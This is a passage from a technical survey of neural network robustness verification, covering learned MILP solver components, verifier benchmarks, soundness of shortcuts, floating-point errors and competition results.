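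Timeouts strongly affect these averages. If each timeout counts as a full hour, L2T's nine timeouts on the base network contribute 324 s to its average of 442.8 s. α,β-CROWN has six more timeouts than L2T, which would account for 216 s of the 269 s difference between their averages.

### The α,β-CROWN times do not match the published ones

*Beta-CROWN*, the 2021 paper on α,β-CROWN's bounding method, reports results on the same benchmark with the same time limit. Its times for the method are far shorter than those in the L2T paper. In the table, the average times from the L2T paper are before the slash, and the closest matches from *Beta-CROWN* are after it.

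| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL | 835.2 / 807.9 s | 539.4 / 505.7 s | 258.6 / 266.3 s |
| Graph network | 662.7 / 662.2 s | 268.5 / 280.4 s | 80.8 / 94.7 s |
| ERAN | 805.9 / 805.9 s | 607.1 / 632.2 s | 574.6 / 545.7 s |
| A.set | 377.3 / 381.8 s | 162.7 / 165.9 s | 190.8 / 190.3 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 711.5 / 118.2 s | 354.7 / 78.3 s | 55.9 / 5.7 s |

For the other four tools, the times in the two papers agree to within 15 percent. For α,β-CROWN, the times in the L2T paper are 6.0, 4.5 and 9.8 times as long as those in the other paper. The graph-network row matches a later GPU verifier that uses Lu and Kumar's model. Lu and Kumar's original verifier, with online learning, took 1,794.9 s on the base network in the same comparison.

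If the published times are right, L2T has no advantage over α,β-CROWN on these queries. It would take 3.7 times as long on the base network, 2.9 times as long on the wide one and 4.6 times as long on the deep one. α,β-CROWN's published timeout rates of 3, 2 and 0 percent are also at or below L2T's 9, 5 and 0 percent. These α,β-CROWN results use Filtered Smart Branching. With the simpler BaBSR rule, *Beta-CROWN* reports times of 226.1, 118.3 and 6.1 s, all well below L2T's.

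These ratios are rough because the hardware may have differed. Slower hardware alone is unlikely to explain them, since A.set also depends on a GPU and its times agree to within about 2 percent. But this argument holds only if Xue and colleagues ran A.set themselves instead of copying published times. They may also have run α,β-CROWN without a GPU, with unsuitable settings or in an early version. Their time on the base network is close to the 695.0 s that *Beta-CROWN* lists for an older verifier, Fast-and-Complete, but their times on the other two networks do not match that verifier's.

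### Results on the larger COLT networks

The COLT benchmark has two larger CIFAR-10 classifiers and a limit of five minutes per query. Each query covers every rival label, so the minimum-margin layers are needed. The timeout percentages are consistent with 80 correctly classified images per network.

| Verifier | 49,402 ReLUs, ε = 2/255 | 16,634 ReLUs, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 35.0 s (3.7%) | 43.8 s (6.3%) |
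| L2T | 48.6 s (11.2%) | 88.0 s (13.8%) |
| VeriNet | 80.9 s (23.8%) | 105.6 s (23.8%) |
| OVAL | 85.3 s (26.3%) | 124.8 s (27.5%) |
| ERAN | 87.8 s (26.3%) | 111.5 s (16.3%) |
| A.set | 104.5 s (32.5%) | 166.1 s (35%) |
| nnenum | 115.2 s (30%) | 135.0 s (27.5%) |

α,β-CROWN beat L2T on both networks, even in Xue and colleagues' own measurements. By these shares it solved 152 of the 160 queries, compared with 140 for L2T. L2T had solved about 35 more queries than α,β-CROWN after ten seconds, but α,β-CROWN overtook it on the harder ones.

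L2T still outperformed the other five tools on a network with nearly sixteen times as many ReLUs as the one used to train its chooser. Xue and colleagues did not repeat the COLT runs with BaBSR or random choices inside the same loop, so it is unclear how much the recurrent network contributed. The MILP solver and the relaxation may account for much of the result.

### Choosing exact neurons without training

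L2T seems to have no published replication, and no later verifier seems to build on it, although Xue and colleagues released their code. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) also treat only some neurons exactly, but they choose them with a formula instead of a trained network. The formula requires solving only one linear program.

For each neuron, their formula compares the output that the relaxation assigns at its optimal solution with the output that the real ReLU would give for the same input. If the neuron feeds directly into the network's output, its score is the difference between these two values times the neuron's weight. For an earlier neuron, the formula propagates this difference through the next layer.

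In the robust variant of the running example, the relaxed minimum is at (0.5, 0.5). There h1 is 1.6, and the relaxation assigns the correct output of 1.6, so h1 scores 0. h2 is −0.6, but the relaxation assigns an output of 0.2 instead of 0, so h2 scores 0.2. This is exactly how much the bound rises when h2 gets a binary variable. The formula gives the right neuron the higher score, whereas BaBSR gives both neurons the same score.

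Liao and colleagues prove that the score is never smaller than the true improvement from treating that neuron exactly. A neuron with a score of 0 therefore cannot improve the current bound by itself. Measuring the true improvement would require solving a separate MILP for every neuron, which they reject as too slow. L2T solves these MILPs in advance to create its training labels, then uses the recurrent network to predict the results.

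On one image and a classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, the formula needed 10 binary variables to match the accuracy that a score adapted from Filtered Smart Branching reached with 22. It needed 4 to match the accuracy that an older score, based only on a neuron's range and outgoing weight, reached with 24.

Choosing which neurons to treat exactly is a different problem from choosing the order in which to branch on them. With 45 neurons chosen by the formula, Gurobi took 252 s with its own branching order, 251 s with an order based on the adapted splitting score, and 448 s with the formula's ranking. The formula's ranking comes from a single solution of the relaxation, so it can be wrong in other branches. These results support leaving the order to the solver, as L2T does.

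Liao and colleagues also avoid a loop like L2T's. They criticise a 2023 tool by Afzal, Gupta and Akshay that repeatedly adds binary variables to the program for the same output. The programs become slow to solve, the rounds must run one after another, and the tool handled only networks of about 500 neurons. L2T has the same structure, although it handled much larger networks on the queries its developers chose.

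Liao and colleagues compute the range of every neuron, layer by layer, with a separate small MILP. Each MILP has at most K binary variables, so solving it takes at most 2ᴷ linear programs, and all the MILPs for a layer can run in parallel. The tighter ranges then improve the relaxation in the next layer. On their fully connected digit classifiers, the final MILPs had only 14 to 17 binary variables.

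They first run α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then use the small MILPs only on queries it leaves undecided. The table shows the share of images still undecided and the average time per image for two of their six hard networks.

| Network | α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 s | α,β-CROWN, then small MILPs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 500 ReLUs | 50% in 1,026 s | 13% in 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, 16,634 ReLUs | 20% in 373 s | 11% in 417 s |

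The combination reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58 percent to 8–15 percent across all six networks. These networks were not trained to be easy to verify, and branch and bound does worst on networks of this kind. On a ResNet that was trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN decided every image within 2 s, so none were left for the MILPs.

The combination loses the theoretical completeness of L2T's loop because it limits the number of binary variables and never falls back on the full MILP. Liao and colleagues do not compare their method with L2T. Replacing the recurrent network in step 5 with their formula would show whether the network saves enough binary variables to justify the work of producing its training labels.

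## Learned components inside general mixed-integer solvers

L2T selects which neurons receive a binary variable, then passes the program to a MILP solver. Solving the program involves many further choices, and researchers have trained models to make some of them. Most of this work addresses mixed-integer programs in general, including those for scheduling power stations, and uses robustness verification as one of several test cases.

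While minimising the margin, a MILP solver tracks the lowest margin it has found and a proved lower bound on all margins. It uses quick searches called primal heuristics to find lower margins, as PGD does. It raises the bound by branching and by adding cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation. There are learned versions of primal heuristics, branching and cutting planes.

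### Turning a program into a graph

A general solver receives only variables and constraints, so a learned model inside it cannot rely on the layers of the verified network. *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (Nair, Bartunov and colleagues, 2020) represents the program as a graph with one node for every variable and one for every constraint, as Gasse and colleagues did in 2019. An edge connects a variable to each constraint that contains it and stores the variable's coefficient in that constraint. Each variable node stores the variable's objective coefficient and its type (continuous or integer), and each constraint node stores the constant on the constraint's right-hand side.

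In the running example at ε = 0.5, one constraint is y1 − 1.6 · a1 ≤ 0. The node for this constraint holds the constant 0 and has edges to y1 and a1, labeled with their coefficients, 1 and −1.6. The margin contains −y1, so the node for y1 holds the objective coefficient −1. The node for a1 holds the objective coefficient 0 and a flag marking a1 as an integer variable.

A graph neural network then updates the numbers at each node in rounds. In each round, it transforms every node's numbers with a small trained network, and each node adds up the results from its neighbours, weighted by the edge coefficients. Information from y1 reaches the constraint in one round and gets to a1 in the next. The order of the variables and constraints does not affect the output, and the same trained weights work for programs of any size. Lu and Kumar's graph needs only one node per neuron. Here each unstable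 neuron adds several variables and constraints, but the encoding works for any MILP.

### Neural diving guesses part of the on-off pattern

Like the dives in BaB-Attack, neural diving fixes variables without trying their other values, but Nair and colleagues let a trained model choose the values:

1. For each binary variable, the model predicts the probability that its value is 1. A further output decides whether to fix the variable or leave it open.
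2. Round the predictions for the chosen variables and fix them at those values.
3. Pass the smaller program to an ordinary solver.
4. Repeat with models trained to fix different shares of the variables, and keep the best solution.

The verification programs in their experiments have a median of 170 binary variables after simplification by SCIP, a non-commercial MILP solver. Fixing 90 percent of these would leave 17, which allow only about 131,000 combinations of values.

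Nair and colleagues ran SCIP on each mixed-integer program in the training set and kept every solution it found, not just the best. They weighted a solution with objective value m in proportion to exp(−m). If SCIP finds solutions with margins of 0.2 and 1.2, they get weights of 73 and 27 percent, so the model learns mainly from the solution with the smaller margin, which is closer to a misclassification.

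The model predicts each variable separately, which can lead to bad combinations. Suppose two equally good solutions have the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model then gives each variable a 50 percent probability of being 1, and fixing both at 1 would exclude both solutions. Leaving uncertain variables unfixed reduces this risk.

As in BaB-Attack, a dive that finds no counterexample does not prove that the network is robust. In the running example at ε = 0.5, a dive that fixes a1 = 0 searches only the inputs with h1 ≤ 0, where the lowest margin is 1.1. A dive that fixes a1 = 0 and a2 = 1 has no solution, because no input in the square produces this pattern. But a dive that fixes a1 = 1 finds the counterexample (0.5, 0.5), so the network is not robust. The solver can prove robustness only with a bound on the full program.

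*Learning to Dive in Branch and Bound* (Paulus and Krause, 2023) adds a learned diving heuristic, L2Dive, to SCIP's search. L2Dive solves only linear programs, which usually takes much less time than solving a smaller MILP. After each solution, it tightens the range of one variable and solves again. It stops when it finds an integer solution, the program becomes infeasible, or the dive reaches its length limit.

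L2Dive also starts from predicted values, but it uses the dual values of the linear program to decide which variables to tighten first. Paulus and Krause prove that if the predicted solution is feasible, tightening only the variables that conflict with the dual values makes that solution optimal for the linear program. A good prediction may therefore need only a short dive. On verification programs, L2Dive reduced average solving time by 20 percent compared with tuned SCIP and by 29 percent compared with default SCIP.

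Neural diving is still used for general mixed-integer programs. The experiments in *FMIP* (2025) use it as one of four procedures for turning predictions into complete solutions.

### Neural branching imitates strong branching

Nair and colleagues' other component, neural branching, chooses the variable to branch on. Like Lu and Kumar's model, it imitates strong branching, but it learns from a different score:

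score = (B1 − B + 0.0001) · (B2 − B + 0.0001).

Here B is the bound before the split, and B1 and B2 are the bounds on the two halves. Multiplying the improvements favours splits that raise the bound on both halves. In the robust variant of the running example, splitting h2 raises the bound from −0.1 to 0.1 on one half and 0.5 on the other, which gives a score of about 0.12. Splitting h1 gives bounds of 1.42 and −0.1, and the score is only about 0.00015 because one half does not improve.

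Nair and colleagues divide each score by the sum of all scores and train the model to reproduce these shares. The share for h2 is 99.9 percent. Lu and Kumar's measure separates the two neurons much less.

Strong branching is slow even when researchers use it only to make training data. Nair and colleagues therefore wrote a GPU solver that processes the linear programs for a split as a batch, which is possible because they all share the same constraint matrix. On one standard test problem, the solver found approximate solutions to about 12,200 linear programs in 5.4 s, while a conventional solver would have needed more than 15 hours. Approximate values suffice because the model only has to learn which splits are better.

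### What diving and branching saved on verification programs

The verification dataset comes from a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, with one MILP per image. Nair and colleagues trained on 70 percent of the MILPs and tested on 15 percent. The table gives average times with a limit of 10,000 s, counting each timeout as 100,000 s.

| Solver | Penalised average time |
|---|---|
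| Tuned SCIP | 1,128.7 s |
| Tuned SCIP with neural diving | 1,499.5 s |
| SCIP with full strong branching | 120.9 s |
| SCIP with neural branching | 21.7 s |
| SCIP with neural branching and neural diving | 10.2 s |

Neural branching accounts for most of the speedup. It cut the average time 52-fold, and adding neural diving roughly halved the remaining time. Neural diving without the learned branching rule made tuned SCIP slower, perhaps because finding low margins was not the main difficulty. Even full strong branching, which is slow to choose each branch, was about nine times as fast as tuned SCIP, which suggests that SCIP's usual branching rule is poorly suited to these programs.

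The 111-fold difference between the first and last rows exaggerates the gain on a typical query. With this penalty, one timeout in 100 runs adds 1,000 s to the average. At most 1.1 percent of tuned SCIP's runs can have timed out, but those runs could account for nearly all of its average. The learned components may therefore have helped mainly by speeding up a few very slow runs.

Nair and colleagues also kept timing the solver after a robustness query was settled. They stopped timing when the gap between the lowest margin found and the proved bound was at most 5 percent of the larger absolute value. If the lowest margin found is 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, the network is already proved robust, but the gap is 80 percent, so the solver continues until the bound reaches 0.475. They acknowledge that the actual application stops based on the sign of the objective. It remains unclear how much time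 the learned components save on yes-or-no queries.

The learned components also had more hardware. The combined version used two processor cores and two GPUs, while tuned SCIP used two cores and no GPU.

### Choosing cutting planes

A cutting plane is a constraint that every actual solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. In the robust variant of the running example, the joint constraint y1 + y2 ≤ 1.6 is a cut because the relaxed solution has outputs of 1.6 and 0.2, which sum to 1.8.

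Solvers can generate hundreds of such cuts, but adding them all makes each linear program slower to solve and can cause numerical errors. In *Learning to Cut by Looking Ahead*, Paulus, Zarpellon and colleagues (2022) first tested a selection rule that resembles strong branching. The rule adds each candidate cut separately, solves the resulting linear program and keeps the cut that raises the bound most.

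On 510 programs from a standard collection, this lookahead rule closed about 25 percent of the gap between the first relaxation and the true optimum after 30 cuts, compared with about 15 percent for SCIP's own rule. The lookahead rule reached 15 percent after only five cuts. But it has to solve a separate linear program for every candidate cut each time it chooses one, which is too slow for normal use.

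Paulus and colleagues therefore trained a model, NeuralCut, to imitate the lookahead rule. They added a third kind of node to the graph for the candidate cuts, with edges to the variables and constraints. The edge between a cut and a constraint records how nearly parallel they are, which helps the model recognise cuts that add little. The model also compares the candidates with one another before scoring them. The training target for each cut is its improvement divided by the best candidate's.

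The verification test used 1,807 programs from Nair and colleagues' dataset, excluding any that SCIP could not solve within an hour. NeuralCut chose cuts only before the first branching and stopped when the bound had risen by no more than a set threshold in ten successive rounds. The table gives medians for 276 test programs. The bound improvement is relative to SCIP's, and the times exclude the work before the first branching.

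| Selection and threshold | Cuts | Bound improvement | Remaining time | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP | 279 | 1.00 | 23.65 s | 745 |
| NeuralCut, 0.00001 | 105 | 1.00 | 22.35 s | 671 |
| NeuralCut, 0.0001 | 81 | 0.99 | 20.89 s | 756 |
| NeuralCut, 0.001 | 48 | 0.98 | 22.73 s | 803 |
| NeuralCut, 0.01 | 27 | 0.94 | 24.06 s | 861 |
| NeuralCut, 0.1 | 11 | 0.76 | 25.09 s | 998 |
| NeuralCut, 1 | 10 | 0.53 | 23.35 s | 952 |

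NeuralCut matched SCIP's bound with well under half as many cuts, but the effect on running time was much smaller. The best setting saved about 12 percent of the time measured, which excludes the stage in which the model runs, so the total saving could be less. Better cuts did not reliably lead to shorter runs on these programs. With a threshold of 1, NeuralCut achieved only about half of SCIP's bound improvement, yet its measured time was slightly shorter than SCIP's.

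Using a learned model to select cuts does not affect the guarantee, because the model chooses only among constraints that the solver has already derived as valid. But a model trained on one kind of mixed-integer program may select poorly on another. Paulus and colleagues found large drops in performance when they moved models between four families of artificial programs.

### Configuring one solver or combining several

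A user can also speed up a MILP solver by tuning its settings, without changing its code. Programs for the same network share much of their structure, so settings that work well on some images may also work well on others. To tune SCIP for their comparison, Nair and colleagues tried four settings each for simplification, primal heuristics and cuts. They ran all 64 combinations on 200 programs and kept the best.

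A solver with dozens of settings has too many combinations to test them all. Automated configuration tests only a few, using methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which Anderson and colleagues used to train Charon's policy.

In Paulus and Krause's experiments on verification programs, L2Dive reduced solving time by 20 percent against tuned SCIP and 29 percent against the default, so tuning alone must have saved about 11 percent. A search for better settings should leave numerical tolerances and stopping gaps fixed, because loosening them can shorten the run by letting the solver prove a weaker result.

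An algorithm portfolio combines several verifiers. A parallel portfolio runs all of them on each query and stops at the first answer. Suppose one verifier takes 10 s on half of the queries and 1,000 s on the rest, while another does the reverse. Either one alone averages 505 s, but together they answer every query in 10 s and use 20 s of computing time. A selection model can avoid the duplicate work by using features of the query to predict which verifier will be fastest, but a query could take 1,000 s if the prediction is wrong.

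König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found that no verifier was best on all queries. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, reports how many queries the verifiers solved at ε = 0.012 with default settings. The table covers the ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 queries for each set of images.

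| Verifiers | Digits: solved by at least one | Digits: solved by all | CIFAR-10: solved by at least one | CIFAR-10: solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on CPUs | 1,913 | 42 | 972 | 0 |
| Three on GPUs | 2,308 | 948 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

In the results of the 2022 competition, König and colleagues found that the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other did not. This is better evidence that a portfolio would help than the large differences between the counts for "at least one" and "all", because a single weak verifier can lower the count for "all".

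A parallel portfolio is also exposed to the faults of every verifier in it. If it accepts the first answer without checking, one unsound verifier can produce a false proof before a sound one finds the counterexample.

### General solvers and GPU verifiers

In König's table, the GPU verifiers together solved 2.4 times as many CIFAR-10 queries as the CPU verifiers, which shows the disadvantage of running without a GPU on the larger networks. This is not a direct comparison between bound propagation and MILP solving, since most of the CPU verifiers use exact methods other than MILP.

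The comparison between CPU and GPU verifiers depends on whether a user wants one answer quickly or many answers in a day. König and colleagues point out that a CPU verifier can handle a separate query on each core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole GPU for one. On a 64-core machine, a CPU verifier that takes 60 s per query on one core can finish about one query per second. A GPU verifier would have to answer each query in under a second to match that rate.

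The competition sets a time limit for each query and does not reward this kind of parallel work. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues offered a 64-core machine and GPU machines at equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools used a GPU machine, and the other three finished 9th, 11th and 12th.

A general solver is most useful when few binary variables remain. For smaller networks, the α,β-CROWN team uses α-CROWN + MIP. α-CROWN first computes tight neuron ranges on the GPU, which leaves fewer binary variables. A MILP solver then searches the exact program built from these ranges.

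Other tools in the 2026 competition also combine the two approaches. Vibecheck, which came second, includes MILP solving among several methods. Bright, which came seventh, can pass subproblems from its GPU search to a MILP solver under certain conditions. This handoff makes sense deep in the search tree, where earlier splits have already fixed many neurons. Liao and colleagues similarly used small MILPs to settle many queries that α,β-CROWN had left undecided.

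It is an open question whether learned components would speed up these hybrids. Nair et al. and Paulus et al. built their branching and cutting models into SCIP, which gives researchers extensive access to its internal state. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright all use Gurobi, so improvements on SCIP's branching and cutting rules may not carry over to them.

Neural diving is easier to transfer because it only fixes variables before the solver starts. Nair and colleagues tested it with Gurobi on the verification programs and a packing problem. The combination got within an average of 1 percent of the best known solutions 3 to 3.6 times as fast as Gurobi alone, but it used up to 100 machines at once. They did not compare it with PGD, which needs neither training data nor a MILP solver.

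## Which shortcuts keep the guarantee, and what the fastest verifiers use

A trained model can guide a verifier even if the model's predictions are unreliable, as long as every "robust" answer still rests on sound bounds that cover the whole allowed region. Whether a shortcut keeps the guarantee depends on which inputs it leaves unexamined and the justification for skipping them.

| Shortcut | Is "robust" still a proof? | Does it always reach an answer, given enough time? |
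|---|---|---|
| Running an attack before the verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the neuron to split, by formula or trained model | Yes | Yes, if it always picks an undecided neuron |
| Changing the order of subproblems or rival labels | Yes | Yes |
| Skipping rival labels or subproblems | Yes, if sound bounds rule them out | Yes |
| Searching only within an attack's distance | Yes, if the counterexample is real and the program matches it | Yes |
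| Diving, or keeping a random selection of subproblems | It never returns "robust" | No |
| Stopping a run that will probably time out | Yes | No |
| Estimating the output range from samples | No | No |

### Reordering the work

The two halves of a split together contain every allowed input, so splitting on any neuron cannot exclude a counterexample. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems, even if a trained model always picks the worst neuron to split.

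This limit assumes that the model picks an undecided neuron. If h1 is already fixed as active, splitting it again produces one subproblem identical to the old one, and the verifier would never finish if the model kept choosing h1. The verifier can prevent this by restricting the model's choice to undecided neurons. Cutting the input region has no such limit, so Charon needs cuts that keep shrinking the parts, and even then it is only δ-complete.

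The verifier can also process subproblems in any order without losing the guarantee, as long as each one stays on the list until a bound settles it. Dives drop subproblems before then, so a dive that finds no counterexample does not prove that the network is robust.

### Discarding part of the region

A verifier may drop inputs if it has shown that none of them could change the answer. Agrify meets this condition when the attack's counterexample is real and the program uses the same distance, labels and neuron ranges. α,β-CROWN also drops inputs during its search in at least two ways.

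BICCOS, the method introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cutting planes from the search itself. If the verifier has proved that the subproblem with h1 active and h2 inactive is safe, it can add the constraint a1 + (1 − a2) ≤ 1 to the other subproblems, where a1 and a2 are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. This excludes exactly that pattern. Unlike an ordinary cut, which keeps every real behaviour of the network, this one removes real inputs, but the verifier has already proved that they contain no counterexample.

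BICCOS also uses a score for each neuron's influence to strengthen its cuts. A cut that involves fewer neurons excludes more patterns. Leaving h2 out of the example gives a1 ≤ 0, which removes every input with h1 active. The score can help find this stronger cut, but the cut is justified only if the larger set of inputs it removes is proven safe.

The other is Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added for the 2025 competition. According to the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, it removes safe parts of a subproblem and tightens the neuron ranges. In the example with margin 0.3 − ReLU(h2), the linear lower bound 0.1 − 0.2·x1 + 0.2·x2 is positive wherever x1 − x2 is below 0.5, so seven eighths of the square cannot contain a counterexample. In the remaining corner, h2 ranges over [−0.1, 0.4] instead of [−1.6, 0.4], and the widest gap in its triangle shrinks from 0.32 to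 0.08. The team reports that the method can cut problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

### Replacing the proof with samples

SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by spreading sample points evenly over the input region, starting numerical optimisers from the most promising ones, and recording the lowest and highest outputs they reach. If this range contains no violation, SobolBox returns "unsat", the competition's term for a property with no counterexample.

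The answer is unsound because this range can be too narrow, whereas a range from bound propagation can only be too wide.

In the example above, the counterexamples fill 0.5 percent of the square, and 100 random samples miss all of them 61 percent of the time. SobolBox would probably still succeed here, because in 8 percent of the square h2 is above zero and the optimiser has a slope to follow. In a network with hundreds of inputs, there can be a violation where no sample comes near such a slope. For benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search that never returns "unsat".

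NNV and its successor n2v include a method with probabilistic guarantees, based on conformal prediction. It measures the outputs for random inputs and derives a range that should contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. This does not establish robustness, which depends on the worst input, and an attacker can search for that input deliberately. The example network labels 99.5 percent of the square correctly and is still not robust.

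### Giving up early on purpose

Even a complete verifier returns "unknown" for any query it does not finish within the time limit, and these queries can take up most of the computing time. On one set of 500 queries from the Marabou team, α,β-CROWN solved 193 within the limit of 600 s per query. The other 307 used 51.2 of the total 51.7 hours.

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, train a model to recognise such runs:

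1. Run the verifier for 10 s and record its progress.
2. Let a random forest, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees, estimate how likely the run is to reach the 600 s limit without an answer.
3. If the estimate exceeds 0.99, stop and return "unknown". Otherwise continue for another 10 s and ask the model trained for that point in time.

The model receives the number of unstable neurons, the first bounds, and the lowest margin that the initial attack reached. It also receives the current size and depth of the search tree, the share of branches the verifier has closed, and the time the last GPU batch took.

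Stopping early cannot produce a wrong answer, since it only adds "unknown" results. It reduced running time by an average of 64 percent across three verifiers. The models identified 84 percent of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5 percent of the solvable queries that were still running after 10 s. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN on six of its eleven benchmarks, with totals for all eleven.

| Benchmark | GPU hours: full limit | GPU hours: early stopping | Solved: full limit | Solved: early stopping |
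|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected (5 × 100) | 31.4 | 22.0 | 868 | 868 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 1.3 | 1.0 | 979 | 969 |
| Marabou | 51.7 | 2.5 | 193 | 192 |
| OVAL 2021 | 50.5 | 7.6 | 210 | 207 |
| Vision transformer | 41.9 | 1.9 | 251 | 251 |
| TinyImageNet | 14.6 | 4.5 | 421 | 421 |
| All eleven | 325.8 | 71.4 | 5,785 | 5,768 |

Ten of the 17 lost answers came from the small convolutional network. α,β-CROWN had timed out on only one of that network's 980 queries, so the model had almost no timeouts to learn from.

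The savings are harder to achieve in ordinary use. Kaulen, König and Hoos simulated early stopping on recorded runs, and trained a separate model for each verifier and benchmark on 80 percent of the queries, which have to run to the full time limit. A user with only the 500 Marabou queries would need about 41 hours to run the 400 used for training, and early stopping would save about 19 percent of the total running time instead of 95 percent.

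A much shorter time limit would also have removed most of the wasted time, without any training, because the 193 solved Marabou queries took about 10 s each on average. Unlike a fixed limit, the model can let a slow run continue if it is making progress. Comparing the model with the best fixed limit would show how much this helps.

Early stopping works well for estimating the share of images on which a network is provably robust. The proofs it misses lower the estimate slightly, but the estimate is still a valid lower bound. Early stopping is less suited to a safety case, where a single unanswered query may matter.

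### Rounding errors in both directions

Single precision, a common format for the rounded numbers networks compute with, stores 24 binary digits. Just above 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 or less to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a network computes

y = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.6 and 1, and its margin is y − 0.5. In exact arithmetic y equals x, the margin is at least 0.1, and a verifier proves the network robust. In single precision y is 0 and the margin is −0.5 for every input. If the hardware subtracts the two large numbers first, y equals x again. The order of operations can therefore change a network's answer.

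*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) exploited such errors to build networks whose real robustness differed greatly from what a complete verifier computed, and to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed. Similar failures can happen by accident, as with the false proofs that Zhao and colleagues traced to networks with both very large and very small weights.

Rounding also produces false counterexamples, such as those that Venus returned in the Agrify experiments. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 0.000001. With the tolerance, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. SobolBox's count of accepted "robust" answers fell from 1,122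 to 740, presumably because accepted counterexamples from other tools contradicted more of them.

A tolerance can also change the property being checked. The first running example is robust at ε = 0.24999, where its lowest margin is 0.00002. The point (0.25, 0.25) has a margin of zero but lies 0.00001 outside the region. A checker whose tolerance allows this point would have to treat both "robust" and "not robust" as correct.

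For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule:

- The input must lie inside the allowed region exactly.
- The organisers run the network on it with a fixed software version on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the result cannot be used to penalise a tool that answered "robust".

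Under this rule, (0.25, 0.25) fails. The point (0.24999, 0.24999) falls under the last item, so a tool would earn 10 points either for returning it or for proving robustness. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also uses rounded numbers, so borderline cases still depend on the software they chose.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by widening its bounds enough to cover them all. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness, but their 2026 description limits the claim to CPUs, and PyRAT ran on a GPU machine that year.

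More computing time does not seem to fix wrong answers. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifiers had 900 s per query, and nearly all their incorrect results, both "safe" and "unsafe", came within the first few seconds. Correct results were spread more evenly over the 900 s.

### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

A false proof goes undetected unless someone finds a real counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every query on the vision transformer benchmark as robust, and no tool produced a counterexample. The organisers later found that these results were unsound.

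Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by building networks with counterexamples they knew in advance. For each network, they picked ten inputs and a random point near the edge of the allowed region around each one. One part of the training loss made the network mislabel these points, but only by a score difference of about 0.01, because larger differences made the points easier to find. The other part taught the network to correctly label the points that PGD found during training.

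The goals conflict because correcting the network at one point often made it wrong at points it had already learned. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept training on the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data. They then attacked every network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and removed each planted counterexample if an attack succeeded in its region. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 remained.

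The hidden counterexamples lie in very small misclassified regions. On two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured it, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled input was 0.00026 and 0.00073, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Each network also came with ten ordinary inputs, so that a developer could not assume that every query has a counterexample.

With a limit of 100 s per query, the benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. α,β-CROWN produced ten when it split neurons and seven when it split the input region, and NeuralSAT produced ten and four, respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29, most of them on vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none, but neither supported the transformers.

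The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It mishandled average pooling, in which a layer averages the values in a small window and then moves the window along. The code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without a warning, when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers fixed the fault after they received the test cases. Until then, checking these two leading verifiers against each other would not have exposed the false proofs, so agreement between tools is weak evidence when they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi.

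A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still be unsound, because the test covers only small networks and certain layer types. ACT uses a check that needs no counterexample, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares its internal values with the computed bounds. Any value outside its bounds means there is an error.

The most thorough solution is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Zhou and colleagues point out that such proof checking is so far tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring a proof for every "robust" answer is a long-term goal for the competition.

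### The rankings of 2025 and 2026

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool scores higher on average by returning "unknown" when its answer has less than a 93.75 percent chance of being correct. In practice the threshold is lower, because a false "robust" answer loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the table also gives each score as a percentage of the maximum. The 2025 scores are those without tolerance.

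| Tool | 2025 place | 2025 score | 2026 place | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 (98%) | 1 | 2,344.0 (98%) |
| vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 2,278.6 (95%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,228.4 (77%) | 3 | 1,813.6 (76%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,430.2 (89%) | 4 | 1,725.5 (72%) |
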